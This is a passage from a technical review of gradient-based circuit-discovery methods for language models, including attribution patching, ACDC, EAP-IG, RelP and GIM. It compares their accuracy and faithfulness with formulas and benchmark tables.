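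The test patches random subsets of the remaining components, including each component with a small probability $p$, such as 1% or 3%. For a given component, let $\bar e_+$ be the average effect of the subsets that contain it and $\bar e_-$ the average effect of those that do not. If effects roughly add up, the difference $\bar e_+ - \bar e_-$ estimates the component's own effect. Each patched run provides information about every component, so the test does not need a separate run for each.

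Next, choose a threshold $\theta$ and suppose that the component's true effect is at least that large. Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages with unequal variances, gives the statistic

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar e_+ - \bar e_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/m_+ + s_-^2/m_-}}$$

where $s_\pm$ are the standard deviations of the two groups of measurements and $m_\pm$ their sizes. A large $t$ means that an effect of size $\theta$ would be hard to reconcile with the measurements. If the observed difference is 0.02 and the denominator is 0.01, for example, a large sample rules out effects above about 0.043 with 99% confidence.

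The bound for the whole group is the highest of the individual bounds. It needs no adjustment for the number of components, because ruling out a large missed effect in the group already requires ruling one out for each component.

On a single prompt pair, this procedure found the largest missed effect fairly early. On a set of many pairs, where AtP* had missed no large effects, the bound kept falling as the number of samples grew. The procedure also took much less compute on that set than patching the top 1,024 components on every pair, because it tests each random subset on only one randomly chosen prompt pair.

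The method's weak point is its assumption that effects are additive. If components interact only in pairs, the estimate for a component is off by $p$ times the sum of its interactions with the others. With $p$ at 1%, interactions that sum to 1.0 would shift the estimate by 0.01. More complicated interactions could cause larger errors. The t-test also assumes roughly normal measurements. Kramár and colleagues found this mostly true on inspection, but say that resampling the data (a bootstrap) may be more reliable.

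### Later qualifications

Later work suggests that the two repairs leave much of the error uncorrected. Zhang and Wang reimplemented AtP* and compared its estimates with exact patches on Pythia-410M. The typical error for attention heads fell from 4.4% to 2.9%. For neurons read before their activation function, it fell only from 35.2% to 33.8%, a change well within the margin of uncertainty. They attribute most of the error to curvature in the network outside the patched component.

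This comparison is not entirely fair to AtP*. Kramár and colleagues deliberately read neurons after the activation function, where attribution patching is more accurate, and designed AtP* to improve rankings. Zhang and Wang may also have tested a different version of GradDrop. They describe it as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas the original procedure works layer by layer.

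Zhang and colleagues ran a test closer to the intended use, on the neurons of Google's Gemma-2-9B. They measured 256 neurons per layer exactly and kept the gradient estimates for the rest. On IOI, the error was 1.286% when they chose those neurons by AtP*, which took 3.46 seconds per layer. It was 1.292% when they chose by plain attribution patching, which took 2.61 seconds, about as long as their own method. The results on two other tasks were similarly close. Because the error is a total over all the neurons in a layer, recovering one or two badly ranked neurons would barely change it. But plain attribution patching already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so GradDrop had few left to recover.

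A different objection applies to the exact patches that AtP* tries to predict. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a head that splits its attention equally between two positions with identical values. Lowering the attention score of either position moves its weight to the other, so the head's output changes only when both scores are lowered. If the key at one position were patched, the query-key correction would recompute the softmax, in which one weight falls by 0.5 and the other rises by 0.5, and give that key an attribution of zero. An exact patch to that key would confirm the zero, even though the model's answer may depend entirely on the two positions together.

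## Scoring connections and averaging gradients along a path

Scores for components show which parts of a model affect its answer, but not which parts pass information to which others. In the IOI circuit, for example, we could learn that an S-inhibition head and a name mover head both matter without learning that the first works by changing the second's queries. To find such links, researchers score the connections between components, called edges.

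### Edges and ACDC

Because all components read from and write to the residual stream, every component has an edge to every later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count as separate receivers. Patching an edge replaces the sender's output in one receiver's input and leaves it unchanged for all other components.

Claiming that a set of edges forms a circuit is much stricter than claiming that a set of components does. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 edge circuits from Pythia models on a copying task and tested them in two ways. The strict test kept only the selected edges. The loose test kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge, which raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

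Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full model and works backward from the output:

1. Replace one edge into the current component with its value on the corrupted prompt.
2. Measure the KL divergence, which is how far the reduced model's predictions are from the full model's.
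3. If the divergence has risen by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. After testing all edges into this component, move to the next one back.

One test case for ACDC was the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" so that the second year is later than the first. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found all 68.

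ACDC can handle some redundancy because it tests each edge with the previously rejected edges still corrupted. In the OR circuit, removing the first input changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. Removing the second input then lowers the output to 0, so ACDC keeps it. Which input it keeps depends only on the order of testing. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same task gave different sets of edges that performed the same function.

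The results also depend heavily on the metric and the threshold. On IOI, ACDC missed the negative name movers with the logit difference as its metric, and with KL divergence it found them only when the threshold was very small.

### Edge attribution patching

ACDC needs at least one forward pass per edge for every prompt pair. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues introduced, estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass.

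Let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the sender's output on the clean and corrupted prompts, and let $h_v$ be the receiver's input. Since $h_v$ is a sum that includes $z_u$, patching the edge changes $h_v$ by exactly $z'_u - z_u$. The first-order estimate of the effect is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_{h_v} M$$

An edge's score is the dot product of the sender's patch difference and the receiver's gradient. The two forward passes give the differences for all senders, and the backward pass gives the gradients for all receivers, so scoring each edge takes only one more dot product. Syed and colleagues average the scores over prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute value, and keep the top $k$.

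The gradient of $M$ with respect to a component's output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs that receive it. The scores of all edges leaving a component therefore add up to that component's attribution patching score. A component's direct and indirect effects travel along different edges, so even if they nearly cancel in the component's score, the edges that carry them can both rank highly.

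Syed and colleagues tested EAP on IOI, Greater-Than, and a task in which a small model completes Python documentation, treating the circuits that researchers had found by hand as the correct answers. By AUC, EAP recovered the known edges better than ACDC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, got a very different result on IOI. ACDC had an AUC of 0.98 and EAP had 0.71, although their ACDC run on GPT-2 took 99 minutes.

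The EAP scores were poor estimates of the measured effects of patching each edge. On the documentation task, Syed and colleagues compared the two and found an $R^2$ of 0.27 and a fitted slope of 0.531. They took the slope to mean that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two. But an $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, which would give an ordinary least-squares line a slope of about 0.52 even if the scores and measured effects were equally spread out. The slope may therefore reflect scatter more than a consistent overestimate.

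They have better evidence of overestimation for a few outlying edges. When they moved such an edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric rose quickly at first and then leveled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the change. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone, and they recommend running EAP first and then ACDC.

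Recovering known components also doesn't guarantee a working circuit. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the manual IOI circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, while the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits containing about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges on an IOI dataset with 30 sentence templates. The paper's own method, Edge Pruning, uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

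| Method | Time for 200 examples | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s | 0.92 |
| EAP | 21 s | 3.47 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 0.25 |

EAP was almost 900 times faster than ACDC but much less faithful. Neither did well compared with choosing randomly between the two names, for which Bhaskar and colleagues give a divergence of 0.69. They suggest that first-order scores work better on simpler tasks, such as IOI with a single template. EAP also scores each edge as if all the others were intact, although the finished circuit leaves out nearly all of them.

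### Averaging over blended inputs

EAP gives every edge a score of zero if the metric is the KL divergence from the unpatched model's output. The gradient of this divergence with respect to the patched logits is $q - p$, where $p$ is the unpatched model's probabilities and $q$ is the patched model's. EAP takes the gradient before any patch, when $q = p$, so the gradient is zero. Suppose a patch shifts the model from 90% confidence in one of two answers to an even split. The divergence rises from 0 to 0.37, but EAP predicts no change. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using task metrics such as the logit difference.

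Hanna and colleagues solved it by combining EAP with integrated gradients, in a method called EAP-IG. They run the model on blends of the clean and corrupted prompts' token embeddings, $e$ and $e'$, and average the gradient at the receiver:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{h_v} M\Big(e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big)$$

With $m = 1$, the only input is the clean prompt, so the formula reduces to EAP. With larger $m$, most of the gradients come from blended inputs, where the KL divergence is no longer at its minimum. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP. Three steps worked nearly as well, although integrated gradients usually needs at least 20. Hanna and colleagues suggest that a clean and a corrupted prompt are much closer together than a photograph and a black image, and that finding a good circuit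 may not require an accurate integral.

They tested the method on six tasks in GPT-2 small and compared it with exact patching of each edge. For each method, they built circuits of different sizes by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that led into the circuit. A circuit's faithfulness is 0 if it matches the model's performance on corrupted prompts and 1 if it matches the model's performance on clean ones.

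| Task | Example prompt | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave…" | EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6, while exact patching passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Both trail exact patching up to 500 edges, but pass 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
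| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG does not |
| Categories | "diamonds, and other" | With KL divergence, EAP-IG reaches about 1 by 2,000 edges, while EAP reaches about half |

On subject-verb agreement, EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, which is essential for this task. Nanda had also found attribution patching unreliable for this layer. EAP's circuits also contained many heads with no incoming edges. Hanna and colleagues removed these heads because they receive only corrupted input, and at 100 and 200 edges no circuit remained. EAP-IG also did at least as well as EAP in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. EAP's complete failure on subject-verb agreement did not recur in those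 models, but Hanna and colleagues did not test very small circuits in them.

EAP-IG works better than EAP, but not because it estimates the effect of each patch more accurately. Its scores correlated above 0.8 with the measured effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower, but EAP-IG's average error was not consistently smaller. A method can have both a higher correlation and a larger error because correlation ignores scale. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3, estimates of 2, 4 and 6 have a perfect correlation and an average error of 2, while estimates of 2, 1 and 3 have a correlation of only 0.5 and an average error of 0.67.

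Across all edges, EAP's ranking was closer than EAP-IG's to the ranking from exact patching, but most of those edges hardly matter. Among roughly the top 50, EAP-IG agreed with exact patching more often, and a few such edges can determine whether a circuit works.

### Three paths between clean and corrupted

EAP-IG interpolates between input embeddings and computes every later activation from the result. Other methods interpolate a component's own activations, or use the model's gradients to determine the path.

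The difference matters even for a single component. Suppose an input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, a component's activation is $y = x^2$, and the metric is $M = y^2$. Patching $y$ from 0 to 1 raises $M$ by 1. If we blend the input, the gradient with respect to $y$ is $2x^2$, which averages to 2/3, so the EAP-IG formula gives a score of 2/3. Conductance follows the same path but gives 1, because it multiplies each gradient by the change in activation at that step, while EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change. If we blend $y$ itself, the gradient is $2y$, which averages to 1, so the score equals the effect of patching.

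The result also depends on the number of steps and where they sample the path. Hanna and colleagues sample at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which gives 1.2 instead of 1 in the previous example. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoints 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which give exactly 1. The midpoint rule's error generally shrinks with the square of the number of steps, and the rule requires no extra computation for the same number of steps.

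Work on sparse feature circuits introduced the version that blends activations. Components that run in parallel, such as the heads in one layer, can share the same blended runs, but each stage of the model needs its own. GPT-2 small has 25 stages (the embeddings, 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers), so five steps would take 125 forward and backward passes instead of 5. In tests by Hanna and colleagues, this version's circuits were about as faithful as those from EAP-IG. A faster variant that blends all stages at once did worse on every task except IOI.

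Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging the gradients on just the clean and fully corrupted prompts. This did as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. If a gradient changes at a steady rate along the path, the average of its two end values equals the average over the whole path. The method fails if the metric is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduce the third kind of path in *EAP-GP*. For one IOI edge, they found that the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the straight path, so many of EAP-IG's samples contributed little. EAP-GP instead starts at the clean activation and repeatedly moves in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output on the corrupted prompt. This direction depends on the model's gradient at each point, which is meant to keep the path out of flat regions.

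Zhang and colleagues compared circuits that kept 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges:

| Method | Faithfulness, IOI | Faithfulness, Greater-Than | Time, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

The gain on IOI is large, but the explanation for it is incomplete, because a flat region does not by itself make a path average wrong. If we blend one activation along a straight line and sample finely enough, the average gradient times the total change in the activation equals the exact effect of the patch. Five samples could miss a steep part of the path, but finer sampling would fix that.

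EAP-GP also lacks this guarantee. Its steps have a fixed length, and the update rule does not force the path to end at the corrupted activation. The formula then multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference instead of adding up the changes along the curve. Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to unstable gradients near the corrupted input. So although EAP-GP may choose useful edges, it does not compute a more accurate integral.

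### Dividing credit and predicting interventions

The case for path averages is that they divide a joint effect into shares. In the AND and OR circuits, for example, each input gets half of the total change. This puts all scores on a common scale, so a score of 0.2 means a fifth of the change. Without some such constraint, it is hard to say what makes a set of numbers an attribution. (EAP-IG gives up exact completeness, as the example with $y = x^2$ showed, but keeps the idea of averaging over a joint change.)

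The straight path also suits hidden layers, whose activations are vectors with no obviously correct set of axes. If we rotate the axes so that one points along the patch difference, that axis receives all the credit, because the activation does not move along the others.

However, a path average may not match the effect of any single intervention. In the AND circuit, it matches neither noising nor denoising. The average also depends on gradients at points that no real prompt produces, such as an embedding halfway between "John" and "Mary", and it isn't obvious why the gradient there should matter. When two inputs are both necessary, there may be no sensible way to divide the result between them, in which case completeness is not worth having. For a single edge, one patched run gives the exact effect and takes less time than averaging several gradients.

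Averaging gradients along a path is no faster than patching for a single edge, but it is faster for thousands, because the same few backward passes score every edge. If the path changes only one activation, the resulting score exactly equals the effect of patching that activation. The two may differ when several activations change together.

Moving the inputs together can help in circuit discovery, since a faithfulness test corrupts everything outside the circuit at once. In the OR circuit, a search that noises one input at a time would discard both inputs and lose the behavior, while a path average would keep both. This may help explain why EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit on the category task when exact patching did not. Hanna and colleagues are more cautious about that result, because leaving out heads that normally reduce performance might have improved the circuit's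 performance.

A path average is therefore a reasonable guide to which edges belong together in a circuit, but it poorly predicts the effect of removing one of them.

Path averages, like ordinary patches, also depend on the corrupted prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to remove this dependence in *Beyond Patching*. They compute gradients of the task loss with respect to the model's weights on several paraphrases of each prompt, and look for directions that recur across examples. On twelve tasks in two small models, their circuits were about as good as those of EAP and EAP-IG, or better. Their method scores heads and MLP weight matrices instead of the edges between them.

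### Edges at particular token positions

EAP and EAP-IG usually sum an edge's scores over all token positions, although a component may matter at only one. In the IOI circuit, the name movers matter at the final position, so a circuit that includes their edges at every position contains many edges that don't contribute to the task.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors that result from adding up an edge's scores across positions. An edge with a score of 100 at one position and −100 at another has a total of 0, so the search misses an important edge. An edge with a score of 2 at one position and 0 at another ranks below an edge with 1.5 at both, even though the first has the largest single effect. As a result, the circuit fills with edges that have small effects at many positions.

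To measure cancellation, they ranked GPT-2 small's edges on IOI twice, with and without taking absolute values before summing over positions. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when they used the same ranking method on different subsets of the data. To test for the second error, they compared rankings based on the sum over positions with rankings based on the maximum, and the lists differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between subsets.

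Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives each edge a separate score at each position. It also needs edges between positions, since attention moves information from one token to another. For these edges, the EAP formula does not apply directly, because the sender's vector passes through the attention calculation before it reaches the receiver. PEAP first computes what the head's output at position $t$ would be if one query, key or value vector came from the corrupted prompt, and then linearizes the rest of the model:

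$$\text{score} = (\text{out}^*_t - \text{out}_t) \cdot \nabla_{\text{out}_t} M$$

Here $\text{out}^*_t$ is the head's output after the change. When a value changes, the output changes in proportion to the attention weight on that position. When a query or key changes, PEAP recomputes the softmax exactly, much as AtP* does, so it captures the effect even if the attention weight is saturated.

On Greater-Than, position-aware circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary EAP circuits to reach similar faithfulness. The comparison somewhat favors PEAP, because an ordinary circuit has to include each chosen edge at every position. But including those extra edges implies that the model uses them, so removing them makes the explanation more precise.

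Greater-Than is an easy case, since every prompt has the same length and each position plays the same role in all of them. For more varied text, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labeled spans, which they call a schema. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both carry the label "subject", and the method adds up edge scores within each span before averaging over prompts. In tests on two language models and three tasks, this gave a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than ignoring position. Schemas that a language model wrote and applied worked about as well as ones people designed. The method still requires prompts with a common overall structure.

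## Replacing the gradient with modified backward rules

Averaging gradients along a path takes several backward passes. Another approach is to run one backward pass with modified rules. Backpropagation works from the metric toward the input, multiplying its running result by the slope of each operation. Where the slope is misleading, as in a saturated softmax, we can substitute a different number. This doesn't change the forward pass or the model's output, and it takes about as much compute as attribution patching.

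### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Most of the substitute rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method for scoring the pixels of an image. LRP treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to a unit, for a total of 2, and the unit has a relevance of 4, the inputs receive 6 and −2, which add up to 4. When the shares add up this way for every unit, every layer has the same total relevance, a property called conservation.

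LRP's basic rule gives the same result as gradient times activation for additions and multiplications by fixed weights. Normalization, attention, activation functions and products of two activations can break conservation, so each needs a special rule.

### What RelP freezes and halves

Relevance patching (RelP) is attribution patching with LRP's coefficient $\rho$ in place of the gradient:

$$\text{score} = \delta \cdot \rho$$

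*RelP* lists these rules for transformers:

| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Treat the divisor as a constant |
| Activation function of the form $x \cdot g(x)$ | Treat $g(x)$ as a constant |
| Multiplication by a weight matrix | Use the ordinary gradient |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Product of two activations (gated MLPs) | Halve the gradient |

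Freezing the divisor helps when a patch changes the direction of the residual stream but not its length. In the earlier example, the stream was (10, 0) and the metric was the second normalized number minus the first. Replacing the stream with (0, 10) raises the metric by 2, but the gradient predicts a rise of 1. With the divisor frozen at 10, the estimate is 2. Freezing does worse than the gradient when the patch changes only the length. Doubling the stream to (20, 0) doesn't change the metric, as the gradient predicts, but the frozen rule predicts a drop of 1.

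GPT-2's activation function, GELU, multiplies its input $x$ by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with $x$. Its curve reaches a minimum slightly below zero near $x = -0.75$, where the slope is almost zero. Freezing the multiplier replaces this slope with 0.227, the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point on the curve. Moving the input from −0.75 to 0 raises the output by 0.17. The frozen rule predicts this increase exactly, while the gradient predicts almost no change. For a very small change in the input, however, the gradient is accurate and the frozen rule overestimates the effect.

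Halving the gradient corrects a double count. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 is multiplied by 4 to make one factor and by 5 to make the other, so the product is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the gradient times the change gives 360 because it counts the full effect once through each factor. Halving gives the right answer only because the replacement is zero. If a patch lowers the input from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, while the gradient predicts 120 and the halved gradient predicts 60.

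Freezing attention weights creates a different problem, because credit can then reach earlier components only through a head's values, not through its queries or keys. In the IOI circuit, this rule would give the S-inhibition heads no credit for changing the name movers' queries. The tests in *RelP* omit the rule and use the ordinary gradient for attention. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applies the rule, so two papers that both report RelP scores may have computed different quantities.

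That paper also proves that the full set of rules conserves relevance from layer to layer, but the proof does not apply without the attention rule. Conservation also concerns activations multiplied by their coefficients, whereas RelP multiplies the coefficients by patch differences. The corrupted activations come from a run with different divisors and multipliers, so the scores in different layers can have different totals.

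### Agreement with activation patching

*RelP* compares RelP with attribution patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. The corrupted prompt in each pair swaps the two names. The table shows how well each method's estimates correlate with the effects measured by activation patching, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
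|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
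| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

RelP improves on attribution patching most for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's scores for these outputs are essentially uncorrelated with the measured effects, while RelP's correlation is 0.956. A few extreme values can dominate this kind of correlation, so one badly estimated layer may account for much of the difference. The first MLP layer is a likely candidate, since attribution patching is known to fail there in GPT-2 Small.

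RelP makes little difference for attention outputs. In six of the eight models, the correlation changes by no more than about 0.03, and in GPT-2 Small it falls slightly. The gain for MLP outputs in Gemma2-2B is also small, because attribution patching already does well on them. The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, are more worrying because none of the three correlations exceeds 0.622, even though RelP improves them all.

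In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, which have no gated MLPs, only the rules for normalization and activation functions differ from ordinary backpropagation. The gains must come from one or both of these rules, but *RelP* does not test them separately. Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching became no more accurate after they removed the varying divisor in normalization from GPT-2 small, so the rule for activation functions may matter more.

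### GIM and redundant attention

Edin and colleagues propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which instead tries to estimate what happens when several interacting parts change together. It is mainly meant for the case described earlier, in which a head divides its attention between positions with the same information, and lowering one position's score moves its weight to the other.

Let $z_j$ be the attention score of position $j$, $w_j$ its weight after the softmax, and $g_j$ the gradient of $M$ with respect to that weight. The gradient for the score is then

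$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_j} = w_j \sum_{k \neq j} w_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If two positions carry the same information, $g_j$ equals $g_k$ and their term is zero. Only positions with different information contribute, and those positions may have almost no weight. Suppose the head's weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and the values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output $M$ is 0.99. The gradient of $M$ with respect to the first score is 0.005. Removing the first position lowers the output only to 0.98, so the small gradient reflects the effect of that removal fairly well. But removing both of the first two positions lowers the output to 0.

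GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

1. It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even.
2. It freezes the divisor in layer normalization, as RelP does.
3. It halves the gradient wherever two activations multiply each other: queries with keys, attention weights with values, and the two factors of a gated MLP.

In the example, the higher temperature changes the weights to about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, so the third position counts for more. The gradient for the first score rises to about 0.03, or half that if we keep the factor of 1/2 that comes with the temperature. This is still far smaller than the joint effect, but it makes the score harder to overlook. Edin and colleagues developed the temperature rule by experiment, choosing the value of 2 from results on one model and two datasets.

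Redundant attention is common. Edin and colleagues searched the most influential attention weights for cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients. They found such cases in every input, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

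They used GIM's gradients in the EAP formula to find circuits and tested the result on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions in four models. One of its measures averages a circuit's faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, 0.93 for EAP and 0.27 for random choice. Scores above 1 are possible because a circuit that leaves out harmful components can outperform the full model. A high score therefore reflects finding helpful edges more than reproducing the model's behavior.

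The benchmark's other measure is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. GIM and EAP-IG tied at 0.07, and EAP scored 0.08. Edin and colleagues consider this measure flawed because it ranks edges by absolute score, so a method that correctly identifies a harmful edge includes it in the circuit and loses points. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves the case for GIM dependent on a measure that rewards circuits for outperforming the model.

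The temperature rule seems to contribute the least of the three. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn and scored input tokens with the other two, which takes less compute than finding circuits. For Gemma-2-2B on yes/no questions, they measured how far the model's output fell as they removed the highest-scoring tokens. The full method scored 0.59. Without the temperature rule it scored 0.53, without frozen normalization 0.37, and without halving 0.09. In several other tests, removing the temperature rule improved the results slightly.

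### Circuits and single heads

Zhang and Wang instead used GIM to predict the effect of patching one attention head at a time. They averaged the error over the five heads with the largest measured effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of effects across all heads. GIM was significantly worse than attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. In Llama-3.1-8B, the errors were 30.6% and 19.8%. The one exception was Greater-Than in GPT-2, where GIM reduced the error from 44.1% to 41.4%.

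Rescaled scores could produce large errors of this kind even if the ranking were perfect, but GIM's rankings were also worse, identifying fewer of the top heads in 17 of 18 comparisons. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching found 46% of the top five heads and GIM found 24%. GIM did better on attention heads in general. In Pythia-410M, the typical error fell from 4.4% to 2.6%. Zhang and Wang describe only the softmax change in their implementation of GIM, so they may not have tested the whole method.

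They conclude that accuracy on edges and accuracy on single components are separate goals. In the redundant head, patching either of the two scores alone has almost no effect, so a method that predicts single patches should give both an attribution near zero. But leaving out both loses the behavior, as with the two inputs of the OR circuit, so a method meant to find circuits should give both a high attribution, even though a single-patch test would count that as an error. The important difference is how much else changes at the same time, and it would apply equally to circuits made of heads.

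The benchmark results fit this explanation. On IOI in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, circuits built from exact patches of single edges scored 1.21 on the first measure, while GIM's scored 2.02. On multiple-choice questions in the same model, the scores were 0.85 and 2.47. Even perfect knowledge of what each edge does alone was a worse guide to a circuit than GIM's approximation. (In GPT-2, exact patching was slightly ahead.)

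Modified rules sometimes work on single heads. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) pass a target word's output vector backward through a model with similar frozen values, without a corrupted prompt. They compared the resulting scores with exact patches of all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B on IOI. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. They attribute the lower rank correlation over all heads, 0.39, to roughly 900 heads with negligible effects, whose order is mostly noise.

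### What a modified gradient measures

A modified gradient is no longer the derivative of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* interprets RelP's version as the derivative of a replacement model, which has the same forward pass on the current input but uses linear operations in place of the nonlinear ones. Where the rules only freeze values, a researcher could run the matching intervention by recording every divisor, multiplier and attention weight, holding them fixed, and patching the component. The score would predict the result exactly if no nonlinear operations remained. The score measures the component's contribution with those values fixed, whereas ordinary activation patching lets them change.

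But a rule isn't justified just because it computes the derivative of a replacement model. For any numbers a backward pass produces, we can construct a linear function that has those numbers as its slopes and matches the model's output on one input. GIM's temperature rule defines such a function too. The scores are useful only if they predict the effect of some intervention we care about.

Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving assumes a component affects both factors of a product, while a real head may affect mostly one. If an S-inhibition head changes only a name mover's queries, the ordinary gradient doesn't double-count its effect. GIM still halves the gradient along that route twice, once at the product of queries and keys and once at the product of attention weights and values. Ignoring the effect of the temperature, the head therefore gets a quarter of the credit the ordinary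 gradient would give it. The temperature rule similarly assumes that a change always reaches all the interacting attention scores. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive and say that whether to estimate a joint or a separate effect depends on the causal question.

The best way to divide credit may also depend on whether the method is scoring input tokens or internal components. Jantsch and colleagues varied the share of credit that their method sends through values rather than queries, keys and gates. Scores for input tokens were best when values received 50% to 70%, but scores for internal components were best at about 20%. They chose 50% for both as a compromise.

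Different backward rules can lead to very different circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the scores from RelP and EAP-IG had an average rank correlation of 0.36 on the same examples. For a given task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP layers shared 23% of their combined components. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

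Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use RelP only to propose candidates. They rank neurons by their scores on sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet", then test the top ones by ablating them and swapping in their activations from the singular version. They count a set of neurons as a circuit only if each intervention produces at least half of the full effect.

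## Curvature in the rest of the network, and corrections from exact measurements

Modified backward rules replace the gradient with numbers meant to come closer to the measured effect. Another approach keeps the ordinary gradient and corrects its error afterward. In June 2026, Zhang and Wang estimated that error from second derivatives. In October, Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed Guided-AP, which measures the error on a few exact patches and uses the results to correct the remaining estimates.

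### The second-order term

The error of attribution patching consists of all the Taylor terms after the first:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) - \nabla_a M \cdot \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

Here $\Phi$ is a remainder that begins with the third-order term. For example, if $M(a) = a^3$ with $a = 1$ and $\delta = 1$, the metric rises from 1 to 8, so the true change is 7. The slope at 1 is 3, so the first-order estimate is 3. The second derivative is 6, so the second-order term is $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 6 \cdot \delta^2 = 3$, which brings the estimate to 6 and leaves a remainder of 1.

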